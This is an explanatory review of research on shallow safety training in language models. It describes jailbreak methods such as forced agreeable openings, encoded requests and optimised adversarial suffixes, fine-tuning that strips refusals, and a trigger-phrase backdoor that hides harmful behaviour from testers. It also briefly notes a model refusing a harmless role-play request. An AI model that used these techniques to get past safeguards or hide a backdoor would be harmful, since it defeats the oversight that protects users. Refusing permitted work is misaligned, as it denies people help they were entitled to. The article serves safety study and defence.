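# Shallow safety training in language models: evidence from inside the model and evidence from its outputs

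## What safety training changes and how it can be studied

Safety training is the stage in building a language model when its developer teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It comes after the model has learned to write, and it works well enough that a commercial chatbot will normally refuse to write a scam email. But users have got around refusals by rewording their requests, and a little further training, sometimes on harmless data, has removed refusals from models. Since 2023, some researchers have tried to explain this fragility by looking inside models for whatever produces the refusals, and others by comparing models' outputs before and after safety training.

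### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, so each new token depends on the ones the model has already produced. For example, "help with that" is a likely continuation after "I cannot" but not after "Sure, here is". A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one.

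The model computes these probabilities in a series of steps, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. Llama-2-7B, a model often used in this research, has about seven billion of them. Text enters the model as a list of vectors, one per token, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward block), which works on one token position at a time. Each block adds its result to the vector it reads, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that total into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores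 into probabilities.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes for a given input, including the residual stream. They change with each prompt, while the weights stay fixed. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can also add a vector to it and let the remaining layers run on the result. A direction is a vector along which some concept or behavior varies, and steering means adding or subtracting a direction to see what the model does.

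A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast a number the model produces, such as its error on a training example, would change if that weight moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the error and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers also take gradients with respect to the input, which indicate which tokens of a prompt a prediction depends on most.

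### Pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, and the result is called a base model. It learns a great deal from that text, including harmful material. But predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A base model given a question may answer it or continue with more questions.

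Instruction tuning closes that gap by further training, or fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used only about 13,000 training prompts for this step. After SFT and the reinforcement learning that followed, human raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

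That second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, the language model π maximizes

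$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref is the model as it stood after SFT, and β sets the price of departing from it. The second term is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, pursues the same goal without a reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and changes the weights to make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have a larger effect on the weights.

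Safety training uses the same tools as instruction training on different data. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's version. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behavior, along with safe answers. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched to RLHF with a reward model trained specifically on safety. It also instructed the model to answer risky prompts safely, then trained it to give those answers without the instruction. At full scale, the training data included roughly 0.1 million safety examples and 0.9 million helpfulness examples. In one example, an early version of the model writes a scam email on request, while the later version opens with "I cannot fulfill your request" and suggests something legal. The aligned model is the base model after both instruction and safety training.

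### The two failures, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. It may be a translation of the request, a fictional frame, or a string of characters found by an algorithm. Prefilling is a related method that fixes the first tokens of the model's answer and lets the model continue from there. Unlike these methods, a fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights through further training that removes refusals, either on purpose or as a side effect of training on harmless data.

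Researchers measure both with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under attack. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, for instance, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran 330 harmful requests through each model and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Two choices within this definition greatly affect the rate.

An attack's measured success rate depends partly on the judge, the method used to decide whether an answer counts as a success. Early papers often counted any answer that contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing scoring methods significantly overstated success compared with human judgment, partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. Their method first checks whether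 the model refused, then grades how specific and convincing the answer is. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared judges on attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria gave 2.7%. When they read the final answers from one of the three models, 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. The StrongREJECT criteria do not always give the lower rate, though. A fictional-scenario attack scored zero with a trained classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT criteria. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests and three small open models, and they had no human labels to show which judge was right.

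*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automatic judges with human labels for 730 answers in two datasets. The best judge, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one dataset and 95.2% on the other. The StrongREJECT criteria came second. A judge that gives one overall verdict reached 85.5% agreement on the harder dataset, but only 64.7% of the answers it counted as jailbreaks were jailbreaks according to people. Each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, so the ranking should be read with some caution, though the best judge also ranked first on the other team's dataset.

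The other choice is the number of attempts, *K*. Most papers count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works once in a hundred tries therefore scores 1% with one attempt and about 60% with ninety. Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect without an attack by asking Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, the same 50 harmful questions 100 times each in their original wording. The model had refused every question on a single attempt, but over 100 attempts, half the questions produced at least one answer that the StrongREJECT-style judge scored as harmful.

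In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it validly. They leave out fine-tuning attacks, which they say need a different set-up from prompt attacks. A 60% success rate for jailbreaks in one paper and an 80% rate for fine-tuning in another do not show that fine-tuning is the worse problem.

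### Measuring the distance between two models

Success rates record whether a model failed. To see where safety training changed it, researchers compare next-token probabilities, usually with the KL divergence that already appeared in the RLHF formula. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same tokens it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". After a harmful request, the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), which is 1.354 − 0.208, or about 1.15. At a position where the two models nearly agree, with 0.55 and 0.45 for the aligned model and 0.5 and 0.5 for the base model, the divergence is about 0.005. Identical distributions give exactly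 zero. In the first example, the divergence of the base model from the aligned model is about 1.36 instead of 1.15, so a paper has to state the direction.

Computing this number at each token of an answer shows where two models differ. Qi and colleagues did this in June 2024 and found that the difference between aligned and base models was concentrated in the first few output tokens.

### What each kind of evidence requires

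*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods of testing AI systems by the access they need. Slightly rearranged, the same scheme can order the evidence on safety training by the access needed to obtain it.

| Access | What a researcher can do with it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts, read answers, compute attack success rates | Behavioral |
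| Next-token probabilities | See how likely a refusal was, even when the wording of the answer did not change | Behavioral |
| Gradients | Find the weights or input tokens to which a refusal is most sensitive | Internal |
| Activations | Record the residual stream, look for directions, steer | Internal |
| Weights | Compare aligned and base models weight by weight, delete or restore parts, train further | Internal |

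Behavioral evidence comes from a model's outputs, including its next-token probabilities. Internal evidence comes from measuring or altering its weights, activations or gradients. Anyone with the weights can compute the activations and gradients, so in practice access to all three comes together.

Outsiders increasingly cannot get the token probabilities in the second row. Of 710 model endpoints that answered a test request in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), 164 (23%) returned token probabilities, and none gave more than the top 20 tokens per position. Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro and stopped at 3.0 Pro, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), while Anthropic's Claude never has. A per-token comparison also needs both models' probabilities for the same fixed text. Some commercial interfaces give probabilities only for text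 that the model generates itself, a limit that constrained the tests in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026). The comparison also requires the base model, which companies that sell access to a chatbot rarely offer.

Comparing an aligned model with its base model is a behavioral method because it uses only output probabilities, but in practice it requires downloadable weights for both. Qi and colleagues made this comparison on Llama 2 and Gemma, for which Meta and Google had released both versions. Researchers with those weights could have studied the models' internals instead, so differences in access do not explain why one line of work measured outputs and the other looked inside the models.

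Comparing an aligned model with its base model has the same weakness whether the evidence comes from inside the model or from its outputs. The aligned model has had instruction tuning as well as safety training, so a difference between the two models may come from either. Testing on harmful requests reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

### What "first" and "better" mean

Finding a failure means showing that it happens, and ideally how often. Explaining it means identifying a cause in the model or its training. Different people often do these two things, so each failure has two dates. Each date is the month the result first appeared publicly, normally as a preprint. Conference publication can come most of a year later, so using conference dates would put the results out of order.

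"Better" is harder to pin down. Four tests separate a good explanation from a plausible one:

1. It covers more of the failures. An account of why translated requests work, with nothing to offer on fine-tuning, covers less than one that handles both.
2. It predicts something that nobody has yet observed, such as a new class of attack that ought to work, or a defense that ought to hold.
3. Changing the supposed cause changes the failure. If a small set of weights carries the refusals, deleting it should end them and leave the model's other abilities alone; strengthening whatever is weak should make attacks fail more often.
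4. It gives a reason why the cause arose. "Refusal depends on few weights" invites the question of what in the training data or the objective made it so.

The third test is the most persuasive of the four but also the easiest to get wrong, because it usually relies on an attack success rate. Deleting part of a model can make it produce incoherent text. This text contains no refusal phrases, so a judge that checks only for those phrases will count every incoherent output as a successful jailbreak.

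## 2023: tests on outputs find the failures

ChatGPT users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after the chatbot's release, and developers updated their models against the popular ones. In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt noted that there was still no systematic explanation of why these prompts worked, and they proposed one. They studied OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They could not see the models' weights or training data, so their evidence came from prompts and the models' answers.

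### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can force a choice between these goals. For example, a user might ask for something harmful and also ask the model to start its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training has penalized the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the phrase. A refusal rarely follows such an opening in pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer the harmful request.

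Mismatched generalization happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For instance, a large model may learn from the web to read an unusual encoding, while its safety training probably contains no encoded requests to refuse. The model then answers an encoded harmful request as it would a harmless one.

Wei and colleagues built attacks based on both ideas and tried them on 32 harmful prompts adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They read the answers themselves and counted any on-topic answer as a success, without grading its accuracy. The table gives the share of the 32 prompts on which each class of attack succeeded.

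| Class of attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (request unchanged) | 3% | 0% |
| Request for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Control: request for a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on common refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination for each model | 94% | 84% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

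On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked on 7 of the 32 prompts and the neutral greeting on 2, which suggests the wording of the opening mattered. The sample is small, though, and neither opening worked on Claude. The 100% in the last row is less surprising than it looks, because it reflects 28 attempts at each prompt. Wei and colleagues also ran the three strongest attacks on 317 new prompts that both models had refused in their original wording. At least one attack succeeded on 96% of these with GPT-4 and on 99% with Claude.

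The better evidence for mismatched generalization comes from comparing OpenAI's two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and answered 34%. This fits the explanation, which predicts that some jailbreaks work only once a model is capable enough to understand them. Claude's results on role play also fit. A popular role-play jailbreak succeeded on 75% of the prompts with GPT-4 and none with Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Claude was still vulnerable to other kinds of attack, and it refused even a harmless request in the same role-play frame.

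This account places the causes in the training objective and the training data, and Wei and colleagues used it to construct attacks that outperformed existing ones. But they varied only the prompts, because they couldn't retrain GPT-4 with a different objective or broader safety data. They therefore claimed only "indirect confirmation" and suggested that others look for the mechanism with access to a model's internals. The two causes are also broad enough that most jailbreaks will fit one of them after the fact.

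Later work still uses both terms but has not settled whether they explain the failures. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for the failures are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization from combined attacks.

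### The opening words as a target

Wei and colleagues wrote that the opening matters so much because, once an answer has begun, "the pretraining objective heavily favors continuing over an abrupt reversal". In the same month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an automated attack that targets the opening in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attack adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. A search chooses the tokens that make an affirmative opening most probable, ignoring the rest of the answer. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that has begun to agree enters a kind of mode in which it also goes on to comply. They credited the idea to Wei and colleagues and to earlier work by Carlini and colleagues on models that also take images, where a single target token had often been enough.

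In the December 2023 revision of the paper, a single string that the search had tuned on 25 harmful requests worked on 84 of 100 new ones with Llama-2-7B-Chat and 98 of 100 with Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues also tested strings tuned only on open models against commercial ones, using 388 harmful requests. At least one string worked on 86.6% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 66.0% with Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% with Claude 2. Asking for an affirmative opening, with no tuned string, worked on 5.7% with GPT-3.5, 13.1% with GPT-4 and none with the other two.

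The search uses the model's gradients, which are internal, but only to find the string. Zou and colleagues measured the model's outputs. An objective that covers only the opening words was enough to produce whole harmful answers, which is good evidence that refusal depends heavily on the opening. They did not investigate why safety training had left the later part of the answer so easy to reach.

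### Fine-tuning removes refusals

In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so that it answers harmful requests without a special prompt. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Llama-2-7B-Chat directly. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the rates below count only answers graded 5.

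| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona, none harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
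| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. For the persona data, the table shows the highest rate among several training lengths.

The run with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five gradient steps on Llama. The persona examples contained nothing that a filter for harmful data would catch, but they trained the model to open its answers with agreement. In this they resemble the attack by Zou and colleagues, which also targeted the opening words. Qi, Zeng and colleagues said they borrowed the design from such jailbreaks. Qi, Panda and colleagues cite at least three other teams that published fine-tuning attacks in October and November 2023, including one on GPT-4.

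Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals less, but this damage was harder to guard against because the users had no wish to remove refusals. Larger learning rates and smaller batches, which go with bigger and less stable weight updates, generally did more damage. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested that the original safety data or the pretraining text might have covered the categories unevenly.

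In another experiment in the paper, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of refusals and harmful answers, in which the requests paired with harmful answers contained a trigger phrase. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it. Anyone who tested it only without the phrase would have concluded that its refusals were nearly intact.

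They inferred from the five gradient steps that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model", although they had only outputs to support this claim about the model's inside. The inference is reasonable, since a deep change should be harder to undo, but it doesn't identify the change. They offered two possible causes for the effect of the harmless data. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict. Their measurements could not tell these apart. From November 2023, researchers who examined weights began to test directly whether the changes were surface-level, and some described safety training as a wrapper, a small learned change that hides a pretrained capability without removing it.

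### Alignment as a change of style

Other researchers were also studying how much training a base model needs to become a good assistant. In May 2023, two months before *Jailbroken*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to align it. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and at least as good as Google Bard's 58% of the time.

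Safety was a minor part of the study, and only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model fully or partly refusing an offensive or malicious request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues did not try to jailbreak it. Their hypothesis fairly directly suggests that refusal is also a style, learned on top of harmful knowledge that stays in place, but their experiment tested helpfulness and provides little evidence about this.

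In December 2023, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change alignment makes in token probabilities. For each of 1,000 instructions from existing datasets, they let an aligned model write its answer, always taking its most probable token. They gave the base model the same text up to each position and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The share outside the top three was similarly small in all three pairs of models they compared, each with about seven billion weights.

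The models disagreed mostly on stylistic tokens, such as greetings and transitions, but words of refusal and apology were also common among the disagreements. The KL divergence between the two models fell as the answer went on, and soon after the fifth token the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. Lin and colleagues also tested base models without further training, giving them a system prompt and three well-styled example answers. In their evaluation, the prompted models matched or beat aligned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B.

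Much of the later first-token account was in print by the end of 2023. Wei and colleagues had described how a model tends to continue an answer once it has begun, Zou and colleagues had shown that an attack can target the opening alone, and Lin and colleagues had plotted the gap between base and aligned models by token position. None of them had measured how the two models differ partway through a harmful answer. Lin and colleagues compared the models on answers that the aligned model had written. If such an answer begins "I cannot", the base model also tends to continue with a refusal, so the models' agreement from then on shows little about what the aligned model would do after a compliant opening. In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues gave both models harmful answers and compared the probabilities they assigned to each token. The same paper proposed shallow safety alignment, the idea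 that safety training mostly affects the first few answer tokens.

In their related-work section, Qi, Panda and colleagues credit earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, Zhang and Wu, and Zhao and colleagues, who in January 2024 noted a similar effect across token positions and used it to design a jailbreak. They point out that Lin and colleagues' measurements were not specifically about safety, and they present their own advance as studying the effect in safety training and connecting it to several attacks and to defenses. This division of credit seems fair, because Lin and colleagues used the early shift to ask whether a base model needs fine-tuning at all, and their argument did not involve the attacks.

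*Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) is further still from safety. It studies what happens when a model trains on text from one specialized field. Zhang and Wu used ChatGPT to generate test passages that varied the topic, the style or the facts separately. Fine-tuning strongly shifted the topics and styles the model predicted, but the model learned facts slowly. The shift in topic and style occurred "primarily at the beginning of a text sequence", a phrase that Qi, Panda and colleagues quote. The paper appeared at ICLR in May 2024, but conference papers take months to appear, so the work probably dates from about the same time as that of Lin and colleagues.

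*Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) reports a similar result and suggests a reason for it. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical text markedly changed a model's error on the first few tokens of a passage, where the topic is least certain, as if the model now expected medicine from the first word. Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's expectations about topics when the training text came with its topic stated beforehand.

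Fine-tuning on medical text also produces a large early shift in probabilities, and instruction tuning probably does too, so the shift is not specific to safety training. Linking it to jailbreaks required showing that changing the shift also changes the attack success rate.

### How much of safety is superficial

None of these studies measured how much of alignment is superficial. Chen, Perin and colleagues raised this objection in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, first published in February 2025, and tried to measure the amount. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by restyling tokens, without changing how it represents the relationships between them. To isolate it, they took from aligned models only the changes to the final step, in which a model turns its internal result into a choice of token. They then compared models with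 only these changes to fully aligned models.

The superficial part accounted for a significant share of alignment, especially for safety and avoiding toxic language, but tasks that require reasoning or an understanding of context still depended on deeper changes. Chen and colleagues also transferred the superficial part from a smaller model to a larger one and used it to restore alignment in models that had lost it. This is stronger evidence than a success rate alone, because adding the supposed cause brought the behavior back.

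Chen and colleagues' "superficial" does not mean the same as "shallow" in the first-token account. They isolated a change at the last step of the computation that a model performs for every token, whereas the first-token account concerns a token's position in the answer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes a related complaint about the older hypothesis, whose supporters have cited three different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, that changing a few weights is enough, or that a good prompt is enough. Critics have also exploited the hypothesis's vague terms. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which studies how short a program can be.

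Chen and colleagues could not reduce all of safety to restyling, and the part that remained may depend on understanding the request. An old result from *LIMA* is consistent with this. With thirteen safety examples in its training data, the model sometimes refused openly objectionable requests outright, but it was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was only implied.

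## November 2023 to February 2024: studies of weights find small, removable changes

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues inferred from outputs alone that safety training makes only surface-level changes. A month later, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes inside models. Their models had no safety training. Nobody can list everything a large language model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has deleted part of it. Jain and colleagues therefore built small models with known abilities, fine-tuned them on a different task, and checked what remained of the old ability.

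### Capabilities and wrappers

This required a definition of an ability that did not depend on a model's answers. Jain and colleagues divide each input *x* into *x*_i, which identifies the task, and *x*_d, the data to perform it on. A capability *C* corresponds to a function *f*_C, such as counting the letter "a" in a string. A model *M* with *L* layers has the capability if, for every input that calls for it, some layer *l* ≤ *L* satisfies

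$$\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).$$

Read_l is a linear readout that computes weighted sums of the activations at layer *l*. In the experiments it is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from one layer's activations. Under this definition, a model can have a capability that never shows in its answers. The definition applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits. Jain and colleagues call the definition an idealization. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so they checked its results with other tools.

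Suppose that a little fine-tuning adds a step *g* to a capability the model already has, so that the model computes *g*(*f*_C(*x*_d)). The old capability is strongly relevant to the new task if the result is correct for every input the task might include, and weakly relevant if it is correct only for the examples in the fine-tuning data. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in the same tone, the ability to recognize sentiment is strongly relevant. The ability to spot negative words is weakly relevant, because it works on many reviews but fails on one that calls the film "definitely not bad".

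When the old capability was only weakly relevant, Jain and colleagues could often trace the added step *g*, which they call a wrapper, to a few components in the later half of the model. They say the capability has revived if deleting the wrapper, or training the model to forget it, makes the model good at its original task again.

### The counting experiments

The simplest experiment used Tracr, a software library that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Jain and colleagues compiled a three-block model that counts how often "a" occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained *q* more b's than a's. A model can get such strings right by learning to count b's or by still counting a's and adding *q*, which takes a much smaller change.

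If *q* is 1, the shortcut gives 3 + 1 = 4 for a string with three a's and four b's, which is correct. A string with three a's and seven b's breaks the pattern, but a model that relies on the shortcut still answers 4 instead of 7.

The fine-tuned model behaved as if it had learned the shortcut. After training only on strings that followed the pattern, with a learning rate (the size of each weight update) of 0.01, it was right on 98.3% of new strings with the pattern but only 0.2% of strings without it. A model trained at the same rate on strings without the pattern reached 98.8% on such strings, so the model was able to learn to count b's. The first model's attention block still picked out the a's, and deleting a single weight raised the model's accuracy at counting a's by over 60%. Its answers after the deletion still varied from string to string, so the gain did not come from repeating one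 answer that happened to be correct.

The wrapper finding applies only to fine-tuning at low learning rates. At a rate of 0.1, fine-tuning damaged the compiled counting ability itself, and further training did not restore it. The low rates are the realistic setting, because developers usually fine-tune at rates ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining.

Compiled models don't learn their abilities through training, so Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with a trained network of about three million weights. They trained it on strings from a formal grammar, a set of rules that generates sequences of symbols, and on five kinds of task, including counting. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples involved counting a's and 0.1% involved counting b's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's in strings that always had exactly one more b than a. After 10,000 steps at the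 lowest learning rate, its accuracy at counting a's in strings without this pattern had fallen from 100% to 2.3%. The outputs alone would have suggested that the model had lost the ability.

Three tests showed that fine-tuning had not removed the model's ability to count a's. The first was pruning, which sets parts of a network to zero. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the model's error by roughly −*w* times the gradient of the error with respect to *w*. Jain and colleagues used this estimate to find and delete the neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) whose removal should most reduce the error at counting a's. After they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count a's again and was correspondingly worse at its new task. In the second test, linear probes recovered the number of a's from the residual stream, and their accuracy rose through the layers much as it had before fine-tuning.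 The probes did worse only when fine-tuning had used the higher learning rate and the old capability was weakly relevant to the new task.

The third test, reverse fine-tuning, trains the model on its original task again, at an even lower learning rate, and counts the steps it needs. The model recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps when the old capability was strongly relevant to the new task, and in about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. A control model that had learned to count only b's needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and did so only at the higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is modest, so pruning and probing are better evidence that the capability survives in the weakly relevant case.

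Two further experiments more closely resemble safety training, which teaches a model to withhold an answer it could give. In one, Jain and colleagues trained the model to answer wrongly whenever someone asked for the number of a's. The ability to count them came back about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning.

The other experiment imitated a jailbreak. The pretrained model counted a's when given any of three task symbols. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to count b's instead, using only the first symbol. With that symbol, the model appeared unable to count a's. With either of the others, it still counted them perfectly, provided that pretraining had included enough counting of b's. A probe could read the number of a's from the middle layers even when the first symbol was used. *Jailbroken* called this pattern mismatched generalization, and here the training data and the hidden ability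 were both known.

### From counting to stories

In the last set of experiments, which used English text, Jain and colleagues trained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story came with an instruction that listed its features, such as a twist or a bad ending. They then tried three ways of removing the ability to write twists. The first was to fine-tune on stories without twists. The second used the same stories but added the word "twist" to some of the instructions, which taught the model to ignore the word. The third used stories with foreshadowing but labeled them as having twists. They then trained each model on stories with twists and measured how fast the ability returned. The control model had seen no twists in pretraining.

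| How the model lost its twists | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with misleading twist instructions | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| The same, with twist and foreshadowing swapped | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control: no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The figures are the share of generated stories that a classifier judged to contain a twist. The classifier was right 92% of the time in testing. The figures are noisy, and one falls from 88% to 50% and then rises again. The first method hardly removed twists. The fairest comparison is between the second row and the control, because both start at 12%. After 30 steps, the model that could once write twists produced them 56% of the time, against 31% for the control, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps.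 Jain and colleagues also measured prediction error on stories with twists, and the control never reached the low error of the other models. Probes showed that fine-tuning had removed very little of the information about twists.

### A prediction that arrived a month late

Jain and colleagues concluded that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model on a seemingly unrelated task. They reasoned that training tends to reuse existing capabilities that reduce the error. If the new task needs an ability that the wrapper hides, the quickest way to improve is to undo the wrapper, which takes few steps.

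This came too late to be a prediction, because Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already shown in October 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data weakens refusals. Jain and colleagues cite that paper among similar experiments in more realistic settings. They also mention September 2023 work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that had reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning and capabilities. Tests on outputs therefore found the failure first, and the wrapper then provided a mechanism for it.

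Unlike the October results, the mechanism implies that the damage should depend on the data. Harmless examples that exercise the hidden ability should undo a wrapper faster than examples that don't. Jain and colleagues did not test this on refusals, since none of their models refused anything. They do explain why a wrapper should form, which many accounts of fragile safety training do not. A small change on top of an old ability is enough to fit the fine-tuning data, so nothing in training pushes the model to make a larger one.

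### How preference training reduces toxic language

In January 2024, Lee, Bai and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*). They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights, to write less offensive text. The model was small enough to examine closely, and DPO is one of the methods developers use for safety training. But this training did not involve refusing requests, because GPT-2 was a base model that continued whatever text it received.

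An MLP block adds a sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream. For a residual stream vector **x**, its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i).$$

Each term corresponds to one neuron, whose weights are a key vector **k**_i and a value vector **v**_i. The key vector determines which inputs activate the neuron, the function σ turns the match into an activation *m*_i, and the value vector is what the neuron adds.

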